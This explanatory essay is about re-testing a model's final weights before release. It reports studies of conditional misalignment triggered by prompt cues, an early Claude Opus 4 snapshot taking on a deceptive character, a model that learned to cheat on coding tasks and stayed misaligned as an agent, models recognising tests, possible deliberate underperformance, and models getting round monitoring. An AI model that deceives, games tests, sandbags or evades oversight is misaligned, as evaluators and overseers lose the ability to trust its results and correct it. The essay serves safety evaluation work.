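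Developers rarely train on bad examples alone, so in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless chats. They asked the models ordinary questions, then repeated the questions with a system prompt that required answers in the form of Python code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Ordinary format, up to 90% insecure code in training | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
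|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A re-test with ordinary questions would have passed nearly all these models. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior didn't fully fix models that had learned from insecure code. They looked fine on ordinary questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code. Another remedy is to tell the model during training that the bad behavior is allowed, so that it doesn't draw wider lessons from it. This also helped, but prompts resembling the permission could bring the misbehavior back.

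These experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge, but something similar happened in the training of a real product. Claude Opus 4's pre-training data accidentally included about 150,000 transcripts from Anthropic's research on deceptive AI. An early snapshot sometimes adopted the transcripts' deceptive character, most often when a prompt used their distinctive formatting or raised similar questions about animal welfare. Kaplan also describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training then made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

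Passing a test of general questions is weak evidence that a model will behave well on prompts that resemble its late training data. The developer can test such prompts directly by writing, for each new dataset or training environment, pairs of questions that differ only in a cue from the training. In one of Dubiński's experiments, 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. At that rate, 50 answers to the fishing question would have about a 99% chance of including at least one misaligned answer.

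Different kinds of misbehavior need separate scores, just as dangerous skills do. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways. It also introduces EMERGE, a benchmark with matched harmless controls that a developer could add to its suite.

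A developer can also inspect the weights themselves. The method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores how closely the change in weights between a trusted snapshot and a later one resembles changes caused by harmful training. It uses no test questions, so it doesn't depend on including the right cue. But it needs reference examples of harmful training, and late training that goes wrong in a new way may not resemble them.

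### Models that recognize a test

A well-chosen question can still give a false result if the model recognizes that it is being tested, as Astra often did. Apollo had earlier looked for signs of such recognition in GPT-5.5's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, at least moderate signs appeared in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

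Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose by giving it an incentive to score below 50% on a test. The model scored 99.6%, but it showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested in 52% of those samples, and in none when Apollo removed the incentive. Some of its reasoning named the type of test. The high score may reflect honest effort, or the model may have recognized what Apollo was looking for.

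Test recognition can also hide a change between two snapshots. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. The reference snapshot recognizes 20% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the others, so its measured misbehavior rate is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. The final weights recognize 50% of tests and misbehave in 16% of the others, so their measured rate is 0.5 × 16%, also 8%. The re-test shows no difference, although the model has become 60% more likely to misbehave when it does not recognize a situation as a test.

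Real models are less clear-cut than this example, and researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores. Kaplan cites another study that found little effect when models said they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, the most test-like questions revealed as much change as the others. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo received early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January. Apollo withheld a verdict because the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo considered the results unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

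A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns, so counting mentions gives only a minimum for how often models recognize tests. The counts also depend on the scenarios and the scoring, so, as with other scores, only rates from the same round of tests are comparable. Forkast reports a later Apollo comparison in which the rate was 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a GPT-5.5 snapshot. The GPT-5.5 rate was about twice the figure in that model's own card. If the final weights mention testing much more often than the reference snapshot, an unchanged misbehavior score should not count as a pass, and replayed conversations are better evidence.

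Models might also hide their abilities, so a lower capability score isn't necessarily good news. According to Anthropic's account, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company had another Claude model look for deliberate failure in 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from partly trained, final and helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.6. People reviewed the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit cases. They also examined tasks on which later snapshots scored much worse than earlier ones. Teams running a short suite can repeat that last check with little extra work, because they already have both sets of answers. But *Claude Opus 4.6* also reproduces Anthropic's admission that subtle, unstated underperformance could easily escape it.

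### Searching for differences automatically

All the additions so far require someone to decide what to test. "Model diffing" instead looks for any consistent difference between the two versions. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts from public chats. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and the language model summarized each group as a claim about one version. Another model then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

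The method found changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented, including a rise in the share of answers containing tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. It also detected that a small model trained on risky financial advice was giving harmful answers, although only 3.4% of the new pairs showed this. But it missed a model's planted assumption that its user was a woman, because the assumption almost never affected the answers. Kempf and colleagues advise against relying on such methods alone for a safety audit.

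A search like this would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which changed the tone of ordinary chats. It would have done little to catch the long-running model's worst behavior, which came after hours of work. Looking back at GPT-5.1, OpenAI concluded that an automated search of replayed chats would have revealed, before release, the false web searches described earlier. These were the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

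Developers can also compare the internal workings of the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to software version control, in which programmers review what has changed instead of rereading all the code. The experiment described earlier, where step-by-step reasoning hid the effects of harmful medical training, gives a good reason to try it. Kaplan found that readings of the model's internal state still shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose.

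### Limited release, rollback and outside testers

The long-running model did little damage because few people were using it, staff were monitoring it, and OpenAI could pause it. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it would not have revealed the flattery sooner if OpenAI had judged the update by the same ratings as in the A/B test. The company has since proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly, and their comments are more likely to include complaints that ratings miss.

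A rollback also can't undo what a model has already done. OpenAI quickly removed the results its long-running model had published, but other people had already seen them and used them in their own work. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi praised the company for pausing the model and describing the failures in detail, but rejected monitoring as a lasting answer for models that deliberately get round restrictions, arguing that they will get better at doing so.

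Outside testers can look for problems the developer hasn't considered, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason to use them. Which snapshot they receive varies. In a survey answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said assessors of o3 had received both early snapshots and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.5, US and UK government testers received a "representative launch checkpoint", a phrase OpenAI does not define. The simplest arrangement is for outside testers to do their slow work on an earlier snapshot, save their automated scenarios, and take a day or two to run those scenarios on the final weights.

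A report on a re-test should explain what the second run can show. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim a test was designed to check and give evidence that the result is valid. For a re-test, the claim is that two snapshots behave alike under the same conditions, which is narrower than the claim that either is safe.

### Does a short suite create false confidence?

GPT-4o is the best example for critics of short suites. OpenAI's experts had noticed something wrong, but the company overruled them because the metrics looked good, and it might have listened if it had had fewer metrics. The first part of *Claude Opus 4.6* raises the more general question of whether a model that passed every test for a property would necessarily have that property. For most of the tests in this section, it would not. Dubiński and colleagues likewise warn that clean results after further safety training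 can create false confidence.

The usual defense of short suites is that most developers would otherwise run no re-test at all. A company that releases untested final weights is also confident, but with less reason, because it relies on the full evaluation of an earlier snapshot. Even a flawed suite can detect a large change in what it measures. With Claude Opus 4, readers would have learned more from a rough repeat of Apollo's scenarios than from Anthropic's belief that the behavior had improved.

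This reply is convincing when a short suite is added to an existing process, but much less so when the suite replaces something better. Replacement is a real danger, since OpenAI pointed to automated tests in 2025 when it defended its shorter testing periods. A developer should not use a pass to justify skipping expert work it would otherwise have done, or to dismiss a warning from another source. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to act on such warnings by blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B tests looked good.
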